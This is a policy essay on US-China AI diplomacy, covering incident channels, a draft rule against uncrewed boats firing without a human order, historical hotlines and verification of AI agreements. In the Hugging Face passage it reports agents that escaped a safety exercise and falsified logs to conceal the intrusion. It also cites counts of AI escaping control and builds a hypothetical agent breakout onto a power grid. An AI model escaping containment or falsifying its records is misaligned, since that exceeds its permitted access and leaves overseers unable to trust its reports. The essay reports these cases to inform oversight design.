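According to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the United States and China agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The promise covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year, and set up a hotline for cases that officials could not resolve.

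The limiting phrase made agreement possible, but it meant the rule did not cover much espionage. Hackers whom American officials linked to China had recently taken the personnel records of more than 21 million people from the US government. That counted as ordinary espionage, which the new rule did not forbid. The rule also did not forbid stealing an engine design for an air force, at least until someone passed the design to an aircraft manufacturer.

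In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported on 72 groups that it believed operated from China or otherwise served Chinese interests. The number of networks they had broken into was down by about 90 percent from two years earlier. The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents met, so it is not clear evidence that the promise worked.

FireEye pointed to other likely causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the public exposure of Chinese hackers. The hackers may also have become harder to detect. If they were more careful and chose fewer targets, a company counting intrusions would see a fall even if the most valuable thefts continued. In October 2015, another American security company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to enter seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the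 three weeks after the announcement.

By 2018 Washington was openly accusing China of breaking its 2015 commitment. In November, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the agreement, though he also said attacks had dropped dramatically after it was made. In December, American prosecutors charged two men who they said worked with China's Ministry of State Security, and the Justice Department said the alleged thefts violated the commitment. Beijing denied the accusations.

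Joyce at least credits the promise with a period of lower activity. The threat of sanctions probably mattered more than the wording, and the promise gave Beijing a way to respond to that threat without admitting anything. By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less to gain from restraint. The dates fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the hackers had simply improved their technique.

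The norm held up better than compliance with it. G20 leaders endorsed almost the same rule in November 2015, and Beijing responded to the 2018 accusations by denying the acts rather than claiming a right to commit them. The International Court of Justice reasoned in 1986 that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by citing exceptions within that rule. A denial has a similar effect, though it does little to help companies whose designs were stolen.

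Compliance would be harder to judge for military AI than for cyber theft. The hackers' victims were private companies, which hired security firms that could count intrusions, compare methods and publish their findings. Nobody outside the two armed forces can count how often an officer approves a machine's recommendation without reading it. A rule against this could fail for years without producing even disputed figures like those of 2016. That is a reason to write the first rules about acts that the other side's crews can see.

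### What the talks are for

Negotiators cannot choose a form until they know what the talks should achieve, and Americans who support the talks disagree about that. Brookings reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden administration, has called for safety agreements that would hold back Chinese AI somewhat and American AI a little. He does not expect them soon. Before the May summit, he predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on safety. He recommended a narrow dialogue together with maximum pressure through export controls, which he considers the only way to change China's calculations.

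Paul Triolo does not expect arms control, but he wants a crisis management mechanism in which the two governments define red lines, mostly prohibited acts, in fields such as cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think that both men ask too much for the next phase. They prefer an exchange of best practices in which neither side trades concessions, an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel". They write that red lines might follow after a gradual process has restored some trust. They do not want the parties to aim at "a binding treaty, or even shared norms". That seems slightly at odds with their praise for the nuclear statement, which is now the closest thing the two countries have to a shared norm on military AI.

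During the May summit, a Townhall columnist (2026) suggested a shorter approach, with one sentence acknowledging shared risk in a joint statement and an official on each side with the power to develop the next steps. The columnist believed that the Geneva talks had failed for lack of leverage and that the speed of AI progress now provided it.

The 2015 promise gives McGuire some support, because Beijing made it under threat of sanctions. But that threat concerned an act that China could stop without falling behind in technology. Constraints on AI development would require China to accept the disadvantage it believes export controls are meant to impose, and more pressure might strengthen that belief. MacCarthy and Schonander's caution also has a drawback. If officials wait for trust to improve before agreeing on prohibited acts, the two navies will meet each other's uncrewed boats in the meantime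 without any agreed limit.

Events since July have partly settled the dispute between Triolo and his critics. In September the presidents agreed to a channel for AI incidents. This is more of a crisis mechanism than MacCarthy and Schonander expected, although they had allowed for urgent contact between meetings. But as Berkowitz observed, it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

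Neither president is asking for what McGuire wants. Trump told reporters on 26 September that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and two days earlier had written that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump again opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, but said it also had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

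Xi is more favourable to rules in general. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese account of the September talks, in which Xi said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". Xi also repeated that AI must stay under human control. The principle is broad enough to cover a chatbot or a missile, and Chinese officials have not said publicly which machines it would restrict. Xiao wrote in September that Beijing had yet to state a clear agenda for the dialogue, which left Americans to supply most of the proposals.

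Trump's refusal applies to global rules. He accepted a bilateral channel the same week he rejected a global mechanism at the UN. The two presidents' positions therefore overlap on a bilateral commitment that restricts conduct but not the pace of development. Such a commitment would cover less than Triolo's list, but it could include a few prohibited acts.

### Two views of trust

The disagreement over timing is partly about whether rules build trust or require it, two views that Xiao distinguishes. On the second view, which she finds more common in China, deep distrust is a reason to wait. Chinese officials may then see a formal arrangement on a sensitive technology as riskier than none, because it could expose them to a partner whose intentions they doubt.

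These views can halt a meeting. Suppose an American official proposes that the two sides exchange test methods to begin building trust. Her Chinese counterpart asks Washington to stop adding sanctions first, as a sign of sincerity. Each sees their own proposal as the natural first step, but she takes his as an attempt to win concessions on chips, and he takes hers as a request for information from a government that is still trying to weaken his country.

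Xiao thinks that AI weakens the Chinese view. The technology is opaque, changes quickly and spreads across borders, so the accidents that cooperation should prevent could happen while the two governments wait for trust. She asks for a shared understanding of risk instead. Yet she wrote in September that progress in official talks probably depends on "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and asked both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting.

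The two countries' positions are less clearly divided than this suggests. MacCarthy and Schonander, both Americans, would put off red lines until confidence has grown, which is close to the position Xiao calls Chinese. Beijing made the cyber promise in 2015 and affirmed human control of nuclear weapons in 2024 when relations were poor. Both promises required little of China at the time, so they show that it will make modest commitments without much trust, but not whether it would make demanding ones.

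Drafters can respect both views by choosing a first commitment that would do little harm to either side if the other turned out to have deceived it. A promise not to let uncrewed boats fire unprompted qualifies because keeping it weakens neither navy. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren found that dialogues between the two countries have lasted when they were regular and narrow and both sides saw practical value in them. Godek and Elmgren do not treat trust as one of the conditions.

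### "AI" and "super intelligence"

The two governments still have no common term for the subject of their talks. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written after the 2023 Woodside summit, said that "AI" had no specific meaning in these conversations and could refer to self-driving cars, face-swapping apps or the end of humanity. The two sides' accounts of the summit also described the purpose of the talks differently. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced systems and improve safety, while Xinhua listed a government dialogue on AI among the areas for more cooperation.

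The White House said in September that both leaders would use "super intelligence" for "the applicable emerging technologies", without listing them, but the eight Chinese outcomes include no such agreement. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, when asked about this, the foreign ministry said China respects the American choice of term and the parties could seek consensus as the technology develops. This reply does not commit China to using the term. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* reports that Trump thought Xi "seemed to like" the new name, and that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this.

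The term is unsettled within the American government too. Trump's order of 29 September binds only the executive branch, as Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains, so the definition of "artificial intelligence" in a 2020 law still stands. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition of the new term. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported on 6 December that some agencies were still writing "AI". Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. An American company lawyer, an American official and a Chinese official could therefore read the same sentence in three ways.

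Small differences in wording between the two sides' texts can also cause trouble. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and Xinhua said "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have met only the American deadline. The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns the wording on Taiwan in the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations. The English text says that the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, while the Chinese text uses *chengren*, which is closer to "recognises".

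aisafetychina, a newsletter on AI safety in China, quotes a Chinese expert who wants a "dialogue on terminology" among the first steps. A shared glossary would help the talks in general, but a rule about conduct may not need the word "AI" at all. If it describes what a machine may not do, negotiators can leave the name of the technology to their presidents.

### Drafting one rule

For example, a first draft of the rule about uncrewed boats could read: "In peacetime, no uncrewed ship or aircraft of either side will fire on a ship or aircraft of the other side unless a person has ordered that shot." It mentions neither AI nor superintelligence, so it applies equally to a simple autopilot, today's models and whatever replaces them. Sailors can usually see whether a nearby vessel has a crew, so the limit has some of the visibility Schelling thought important.

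The rule would need to define "peacetime." If an armed conflict begins with the first shot, a government could argue that the shot ended the peacetime in which the rule applied. The drafters could prevent this argument by making the rule apply unless an armed conflict between the two countries had begun before the shot.

"Fire" is probably too narrow, since an uncrewed boat can also ram a ship or blind its crew with a laser. The text could instead cover any deliberate use of force. An accidental collision would not be a breach, but it would still be dangerous, and the side that owned the boat would need a quick way to explain it.

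The phrase "ordered that shot" avoids the dispute over "control" versus "judgment" because it refers to an event that either happened or did not. It should rule out a general order given at the start of a patrol. Some naval officers would want an exception for shooting down an incoming missile, since a person may not have time to act. That exception is reasonable if it covers the missile but not the ship or aircraft that launched it.

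Beijing would be unlikely to accept a text that seemed to approve of American patrols near islands it claims, and Washington would not accept one that seemed to restrict them. A standard clause saying that the rule does not affect either side's legal claims would answer both objections. The two navies could also attach a page of hypothetical incidents, each marked as a breach or not. Custom normally supplies such cases over many years, but an agreed set of examples could give some of the same guidance before a real incident occurs.

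The leaders could announce the rule in parallel statements, as they did with the sentence on nuclear weapons, and each defence ministry could then issue orders to its crews. A memorandum could follow if the orders prove workable. The text should have a yearly review but no expiry date, because the science agreement lapsed in August 2024 while the two governments were still arguing about its renewal.

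The drafters should also decide what happens after a suspected breach. A captain who comes under fire from an uncrewed boat cannot tell whether someone ordered the shot, and her government may be under pressure to respond within hours. The rule could require the injured side to ask for an explanation before accusing the other side publicly. It could also require the other side to reply within a fixed time, even if its first reply is only that it has stopped the boat and is still finding out why it fired.

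## Setting up a channel for AI incidents

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents. If one side's uncrewed boat fires on the other's ship, the ship's captain can get an explanation only if someone on the boat's side takes the question, finds out what happened and replies before her government retaliates. The channel could make this possible for some accidents. Each government's list of results describes the agreement in one sentence, and officials have added little since.

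### When a fault looks like an attack

Xiao names three failures that a rival could mistake for hostile acts: a false warning, a misclassification, and an unintended cyber operation. In each case, the victim feels the effect before anyone knows the cause. Investigators can need weeks to trace a network intrusion, and the trail may end at a rented server that anyone could have used. When human hackers did the work, governments could often wait for the results. A software agent can enter many systems in an hour, so while the damage is still spreading, officials may have to choose between blocking it, retaliating, and waiting.

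AI can also produce the false accusation. The report about the Chinese cargo ship came from a chatbot that an analyst at the American special operations command had used for a routine task, according to Huxiu's summary of the CNN story. Aircraft were already in the air when the senior analyst rejected it. An incident channel would probably not have prevented a boarding, because officers who believed that the ship carried nuclear parts would have been unlikely to warn Beijing. It would have been useful an hour after a boarding, when Chinese leaders would have needed to know whether it was a mistake or a new American policy of seizing their ships.

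Published accounts of the Hugging Face case differ on basic facts. Xiao describes one OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during a test. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the platform during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Both accounts are second-hand, so a delegate who wants to use the case should first get the number of agents and the order of events from OpenAI and Hugging Face. Otherwise, American and Chinese officials could lose meeting time arguing about how many agents were involved.

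The falsified logs matter most for a channel between governments, because a government would naturally send its logs to prove to a suspicious rival that an intrusion was an accident. If the agent has altered the logs, an honest government will pass on false information, and the rival may later discover this and conclude that the whole explanation was a lie. Messages should therefore separate what a machine recorded from what a person has checked.

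OpenAI and Hugging Face could also deal with each other directly. If the agents had entered a Chinese platform, OpenAI's engineers might not have known whom to call, and their lawyers might have advised them not to contact anyone. Beijing had an interest even in the actual incident, because Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face and would want to know whether anyone had altered them.

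### What the governments agreed

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes English versions of the White House fact sheet and the Chinese text, both of which promise "a bilateral communication channel". The Chinese-language list that Xinhua published uses the neutral phrase *goutong qudao*, "communication channel". American officials and journalists have preferred "hotline" and "alert system", which suggest speed and a duty to warn.

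Bessent told an audience in New York in November that the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that he described prompt notices about incidents involving each country's models, but gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's commerce ministry lists the channel among the results of the trade talks.

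#### Who answers

Neither government has said which office will staff the channel. On 24 September a New York Times reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm Bessent's account of an emergency line, and spokesman Guo Jiakun referred the reporter to the "competent department", according to Yicai. Huxiu notes that no Chinese body has publicly taken responsibility for the channel. The US Treasury negotiated it under Bessent, but Treasury staff do not investigate computer intrusions. Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would probably need dedicated technical staff, either at its existing AI safety institute or at a new regulator.

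#### What counts as an incident

Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the Americans proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats, but that the fact sheet does not define such threats. According to Huxiu, the difficulty for Beijing is who decides that a threat is serious. If Washington alone sets the threshold, China could have to answer for every Chinese model that worries an American official, while American failures fall below it.

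The experts' definitions would also cover different incidents. Triolo would expect an alert when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on events that do grave damage to people, property or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally knocking a hospital offline. The Hugging Face intrusion would easily meet Triolo's definition but might not meet Chan's. Xiao's list, the longest, includes major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by the most advanced models, significant AI-enabled cyber events, large failures affecting critical infrastructure, and vulnerability notices.

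A low reporting threshold would overwhelm the people on duty. Huxiu cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, which had recorded 1,664 cases of AI escaping control by August 2026, including 306 in July, about ten a day. Most would not interest a foreign ministry. A workable definition could start with effects, as Chan's does, and add a short list of systems where any unexplained AI activity should prompt a message, such as power grids, hospitals, banks and military networks.

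Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction helps investigators, but a duty officer cannot apply it in the first hours because the officer does not yet know whether the event was deliberate. The threshold for using the channel should therefore depend on what the officer can observe.

Bessent's phrase about each country's models also leaves unclear who should respond when a model from one country is run in another. Anyone can download an open Chinese model, change it and run it in Texas. If that copy attacks a bank in Shanghai, Washington can stop the system, while Beijing can question the developer but has no power over the user. The government that can stop the system should have to respond, wherever the model came from. The arrangement does not cover incidents in other countries. According to VOA, Australia said that an OpenAI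 agent had breached a government health data portal there, and the US-China channel would give Canberra no way to ask about it.

#### How fast notice is due

The only standard on record for how quickly the two governments should notify each other is "prompt." Their speed depends largely on how soon each learns of an incident from its own companies, which is why Triolo thinks both countries need domestic reporting systems before they can agree on a threshold for notification. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cyber incident. Congress set a 72-hour limit in a 2022 law on the same subject. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

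These laws cover different events, but they suggest that Beijing may often know about damage in China days before companies have to tell Washington that an American agent caused it. A fixed deadline for the full explanation would therefore be unrealistic. Governments could meet a deadline for acknowledging a message, perhaps 30 minutes, without relying on any company.

#### Whether the receiver may ask questions

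Bessent described a channel for sending alerts. A government can only send an alert if it knows something has gone wrong, and when an AI agent escapes, the victim will often find out first. A channel that carries only alerts would then go unused in the most critical hours, while each government waited to hear from the other.

In 2013, Washington and Moscow opened an existing line to "formal inquiries about cybersecurity incidents of national concern", according to their joint statement, reprinted by the American Presidency Project. The 2015 US-China promise on cyber theft came with a similar duty to answer requests for help, and ministers were to review the "timeliness and quality" of the answers, according to the text quoted in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015). Negotiators could reuse that language for AI with few changes. An AI agreement need not require full answers,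 and "we cannot discuss that" should be an acceptable reply to any question except whether the system is still running.

### What earlier lines achieved

#### Moscow and Washington, 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to reach American officials in readable form. The Soviet embassy in Washington gave its urgent telegrams to a bicycle messenger. The two governments set up a direct line the following summer. People called it the "red telephone", but SecurityWeek's *Russia and US Setup Cybersecurity Hotline* points out that no phones were involved. The line carried typed text, which each side wrote in its own language and the receiver translated. Nobody had to rely on a hurried interpreter, and leaders had time to think before replying.

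Operators tested the line every hour. Its first serious use came in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours. Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the crew. The Soviet navy could otherwise have mistaken the aircraft for the start of an intervention.

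That message worked because the Americans knew what their own aircraft were doing, whereas the owner of an escaped AI agent may not know what the agent is doing. Soviet officers could also check the explanation to some extent by watching where the aircraft went.

#### Incidents at sea, 1972

The navies needed a more routine channel. In the 1960s American and Soviet crews regularly harassed each other, and in May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 forbade crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, set out signals for them to use, and called for several days' notice of dangerous activities. Naval attachés exchanged information about collisions, and officers from the two navies met once a year to review the incidents.

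The yearly meetings continued through most of the tense early 1980s. Officers handled them quietly, and because both navies had crews at risk, neither gained much by staying away. American officials credited the agreement with a fall in dangerous encounters, though the two navies may also have become more careful for other reasons. The agreement did not stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, during a dispute over the right to sail there, because the meetings could correct a reckless captain but not a decision made in Moscow.

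#### Beijing and Washington

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provides for regular meetings between the two armed forces about safety at sea and in the air, with working groups on particular problems. It is not a hotline, and it contains no detailed rules of conduct like those of 1972. The two countries added such rules only in 2014, in a separate memorandum.

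Three years after the signing, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone with authority. The presidents already had a direct line, but Chinese officials apparently did not want to speak before their leaders had settled on a position.

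In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled the maritime safety meetings and talks between theatre commanders and defence policy officials. The hotline remained in place, although UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* describes it as suspended. But six months later, after the balloon affair, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The presidents agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts, and the maritime talks resumed the following April. UA.News, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reports that contacts through the restored channel were limited.

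American officials tend to see these contacts as a safety measure that should be most reliable when relations are bad. Beijing saw an American visit to Taiwan as the cause of the danger, and believed that continuing normal meetings would have suggested that China accepted the visit. Chinese officers also suspect that good emergency lines make it easier for American forces to operate close to China's coast. Both views are understandable, but an incident channel needs someone to answer even when the Chinese government is angry.

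Negotiators can reduce this risk but not remove it. They could agree in the channel's terms to keep it open when other contacts stop. They could also keep its subject narrow enough that answering implies no judgement about anything else. Hourly tests would help too, because someone would then have to order the operators to stop replying, and the other side would notice.

### Two designs for the channel

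Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body, the US-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, modelled on the 1998 maritime agreement. It would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange routine information about risks and domestic rules, set procedures for notifying the other side, and hold consultations and reviews after an incident. A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, covering civilian and military matters. The two governments would set it up in phases.

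The proposal fills most of the gaps in the September agreement. Shared definitions would establish what counts as an incident, and the notification procedures could specify the offices and deadlines. Drafters could also use those procedures to give each side a right to question the other during an incident, which is not among the listed functions. Including company representatives is sensible because they will usually know more than any official about a misbehaving model, but they may be reluctant to describe failures in front of competitors and foreign regulators.

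The maritime agreement is a mixed precedent. It has lasted 28 years, and officers returned to it after the break in 2022, which suggests that the two countries can sustain a narrow, regular dialogue. But it did not prevent the collision of 2001, and American participants complained that Chinese delegates used safety meetings to challenge the legality of American surveillance flights. An AI dialogue could similarly drift towards chip controls or the copying of models. A fixed agenda that begins with a list of recent incidents would make that less likely.

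Xiao suggests starting smaller. She thinks both governments still need to build their capacity, so she would begin with designated emergency contact points between relevant agencies and make the arrangement more formal as the dialogue matures. The governments could set up the contact points in weeks, since this requires only names, phone numbers and a promise to answer.

The weakness is that a contact may lack both information and the authority to share it. If several agencies in each country have their own contacts, each might also wait for another to answer an urgent question. It would be safer for each government to have one desk, staffed around the clock and supported by agency specialists. The United States and Russia did roughly this in 2013 when they used their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which dated from 1987 and were already staffed day and night in the State Department and the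 Russian defence ministry. The Obama administration used that line in October 2016 to warn Russia about hacking connected with the American election. Russia received the message but continued to deny the hacking.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, stresses practice. In its commentary on the September plans, *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". The hourly tests of the Moscow line were one such habit, and monthly drills with invented incidents could be another. An AI incident could also damage the networks that carry the warning, a problem the official statements leave out, so the channel needs a second route that does not depend on the public internet. The institute's separate CATALINK project, which aims to build a resilient global communications system, addresses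 this problem.

The two designs work well together. Contact points could open the channel soon, and the review meeting that Godek and Elmgren propose would give the people running it a reason to improve. If the two governments waited until the larger structure was finished, they would have no such channel in the meantime.

### The military working group

The two militaries are setting up their own channel. Their Crisis Communication and Crisis Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. The Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, from the office that handles the Chinese military's foreign contacts, led the Chinese side. UA.News reports that they discussed practical ways to reduce risk and exchange information quickly, and that the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreements. It was the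 first such meeting since Beijing announced in September that the two militaries would speed up their memorandum on crisis communication.

Other contacts suggest that the effort is serious. The defence ministers, Pete Hegseth and Dong Jun, agreed to establish military channels when they met in Malaysia in October 2025. In August 2026 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, held talks in Canada with General Yang Zhibin of China's Eastern Theater Command, which covers the area around Taiwan. The commanders had not met in person for two years.

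Nothing published connects the working group with the AI channel. They were agreed in the same week of September, but defence officials run one and the trade negotiators lead the other. Godek and Elmgren would keep some of this division by adapting existing defence channels for physical accidents involving military AI, such as a drone ramming a ship. The boundary is less clear in computer networks. A civilian AI agent could accidentally enter a logistics system that supplies both armed forces and shops, and nobody would know at first which channel to use.

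A short rule could require whoever receives a message first to acknowledge it, pass it to the other desk in the same capital within 15 minutes, and tell the sender who now has it. An incident that involves nuclear command systems (NC3) needs a faster route. Sisson told VOA that communication in such a case should quickly reach both leaders. That would mean bypassing the trade officials and most of the military hierarchy.

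### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose an American AI company is testing an agent that looks for flaws in power grid software. The test is meant to run on a closed network, but the agent gets out through a supplier's maintenance server and reaches a power company in eastern China. It is January, and the time is 2 p.m. in Beijing and 1 a.m. in Washington. The table assumes that the two governments have agreed on staffed desks, written messages and a right to ask.

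| Time | What happens | Message | Kept back | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent's commands shut down substations, and 200,000 homes lose power | None | | Managers blame old equipment and hide the intrusion |
| 1 hour | The company reports to regulators, who trace the commands to rented servers in Virginia | None | | Security officials assume an attack and prefer to watch the intruder in secret |
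| 2 hours | Beijing asks Washington whether it knows the source and can stop it | Time, effect, server addresses | The layout of the grid and the tracing method | The duty officer cannot get permission to write, or nobody in Washington answers |
| 2½ hours | Washington acknowledges and asks the server company who its customer is | Receipt, and the time of the next message | Guesses about the cause | Lawyers delay even the receipt, and silence looks like guilt |
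| 6 hours | The AI company finds the agent and stops it | A private test, no government order, time of the stop, addresses to block | The agent's abilities and the safeguards that failed | A copy is still running, or the agent has altered the logs |
| 12 hours | Chinese engineers find traces at a second company and ask about copies | Digital fingerprints of the agent's files | Details of the supplier's flaw, until a repair is ready | An intelligence agency wants to keep the flaw for its own use |
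| 24 hours | Both governments speak publicly | Draft statements, one hour in advance | Disputes about blame | A minister calls it an attack on television first |
| 2 weeks | Specialists review the case | A joint timeline | Model weights and unpublished test results | New sanctions lead one side to cancel the meeting |

Much depends on the message at two hours, which requires Beijing to reveal that it has found the intruder. A security service dealing with a real attack would rather conceal that. If the officials on duty first debate the question during the outage, they will probably choose silence. Each government should decide for itself beforehand that damage to electricity supply justifies asking at once. A form whose fields lawyers have already cleared would spare the duty officer from deciding what is secret in the middle of the night.

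The reply at six hours is the hardest to believe, because an American government that had attacked the grid deliberately would also blame a test that went wrong. If the disruption ends when Washington says it will, Beijing learns that Americans can control the agent, but not that they released it by accident. Washington could offer better evidence by naming American companies that the same agent had entered the same night, which an attacker would be unlikely to arrange and Chinese officials could check by contacting the companies. The joint review would also help, since a false story is harder to sustain through two weeks of technical questions than in one message.

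The supplier's flaw creates a conflict inside the American government. Chinese engineers need to fix it or another agent could use it, and American grids may run the same software. But the American agencies that defend networks work alongside agencies that break into them, and the latter would be interested in a flaw in Chinese power systems. The sensible course is to tell the supplier immediately and let it send the fix to every customer. China could then fix the flaw without Washington having to describe it to Beijing.

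Wording could also cause trouble. In April 2001 the American ambassador ended the dispute over the surveillance plane with a letter that said "very sorry" about the pilot's death and the plane's unauthorised landing. Washington said this was not an apology, but the Chinese version used a term close to one. That ambiguity helped to bring the crew home, but it may make lawyers wary of messages that could be read as admissions. The channel's terms should state that no message admits legal liability, so that an official can write "our company's agent caused this" without first asking how much it might cost.

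If the agent were Chinese and the power company American, the message at two hours would have to go the other way. American agencies said in 2024 that hackers working for the Chinese state had hidden inside American infrastructure to prepare for attacks in a future conflict, so many officials in Washington would see the outage as the start of that conflict. China's security ministry made its own accusation in 2025, that the NSA had broken into the centre that keeps China's official time. The Chinese desk would also probably need permission from several bodies before it could name a company or describe a model. It should at least be able, without asking permission, to acknowledge the question and say when it will reply.

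## Checking that the lines hold and do not spread

In the hypothetical power-grid accident, Chinese engineers could test the American explanation because the agent had left traces in other companies' networks. Violations of most limits on military AI would leave no such evidence, so one side could cross a line for years without the other noticing. An understanding can also fail openly, if each government keeps adding to the subjects it refuses to discuss until the delegates have nothing left to talk about. Fixing one problem can worsen the other, because a government that wants to check its rival's promises has to ask about subjects the rival doesn't want to discuss.

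### What the other side can see

Some military uses of AI are visible. A passing crew can tell that a boat has nobody on board, and satellites photograph the ports and airfields where uncrewed craft gather. Armed forces also reveal much through exercises, contracts and published doctrine. After a strike, analysts may recover pieces of the weapon and identify its chips.

None of this shows who or what decided to fire. A drone that waits for an officer's approval and one that fires by itself can be the same aircraft with a different setting, and its operators can change the setting back before an inspector arrives. Outsiders can learn even less about command systems. They might learn that a headquarters has bought a language model, but not whether the general reads its advice critically or simply approves it.

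Missiles are much easier to count because they are large, few and slow to build. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, gave every missile an identifying number and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. On some visits inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a harder case under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, although the two looked alike from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that passed through the closed canister, since the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. Such checks compare a physical measurement with an agreed standard, and nobody has an equivalent that would reveal a harmful AI system before it does damage.

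Software has no physical container for inspectors to measure. Anyone can copy it in minutes, so a government cannot prove that it has destroyed every copy, and an overnight update can invalidate the previous day's inspection. Inspectors would also need evidence such as the model itself and its test record, which there are good reasons to keep in a closed area.

Nuclear arms control is also a weak model to copy now. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, expresses doubt that governments can rebuild treaty-based control in a world of three nuclear "peers". It describes agreements about AI's role in nuclear matters as more promising, because concern about AI has already led to modest progress outside traditional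 treaties.

### What recent work on verification offers

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements is about training the most advanced models. This is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Data centres would hand over logs, and special chips could use cryptography to show how their owners had used them without revealing the model. The agreement would only warn each government of what the other was about to build, without requiring either to slow down.

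Even inspectors with access to a data centre would find no physical trace separating a permitted computation from a prohibited one, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, whereas inspectors at a uranium plant can measure how enriched the material is. The paper therefore favours hardware that monitors computations as they happen and ideally blocks violations, and suggests that the US government contract with the chipmaker Nvidia to design it. Beijing would probably reject an American design. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold in China, and a chip that reports on its user is close to what they feared.

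Other researchers would rely on several imperfect checks at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also find that many of the ideal tools are not yet available, but think that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for them.

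The layers that depend on people would not work equally well in both countries. An American engineer could report a violation to a newspaper or to Congress, while a Chinese engineer who reported one to foreigners could face prosecution for leaking state secrets.

More inspections would help, but governments have found it hard to agree on how many to allow. In early 1963, according to War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each visit was also a chance to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' figures. The treaty the two governments signed that year left out underground tests,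 the kind that would have needed inspections.

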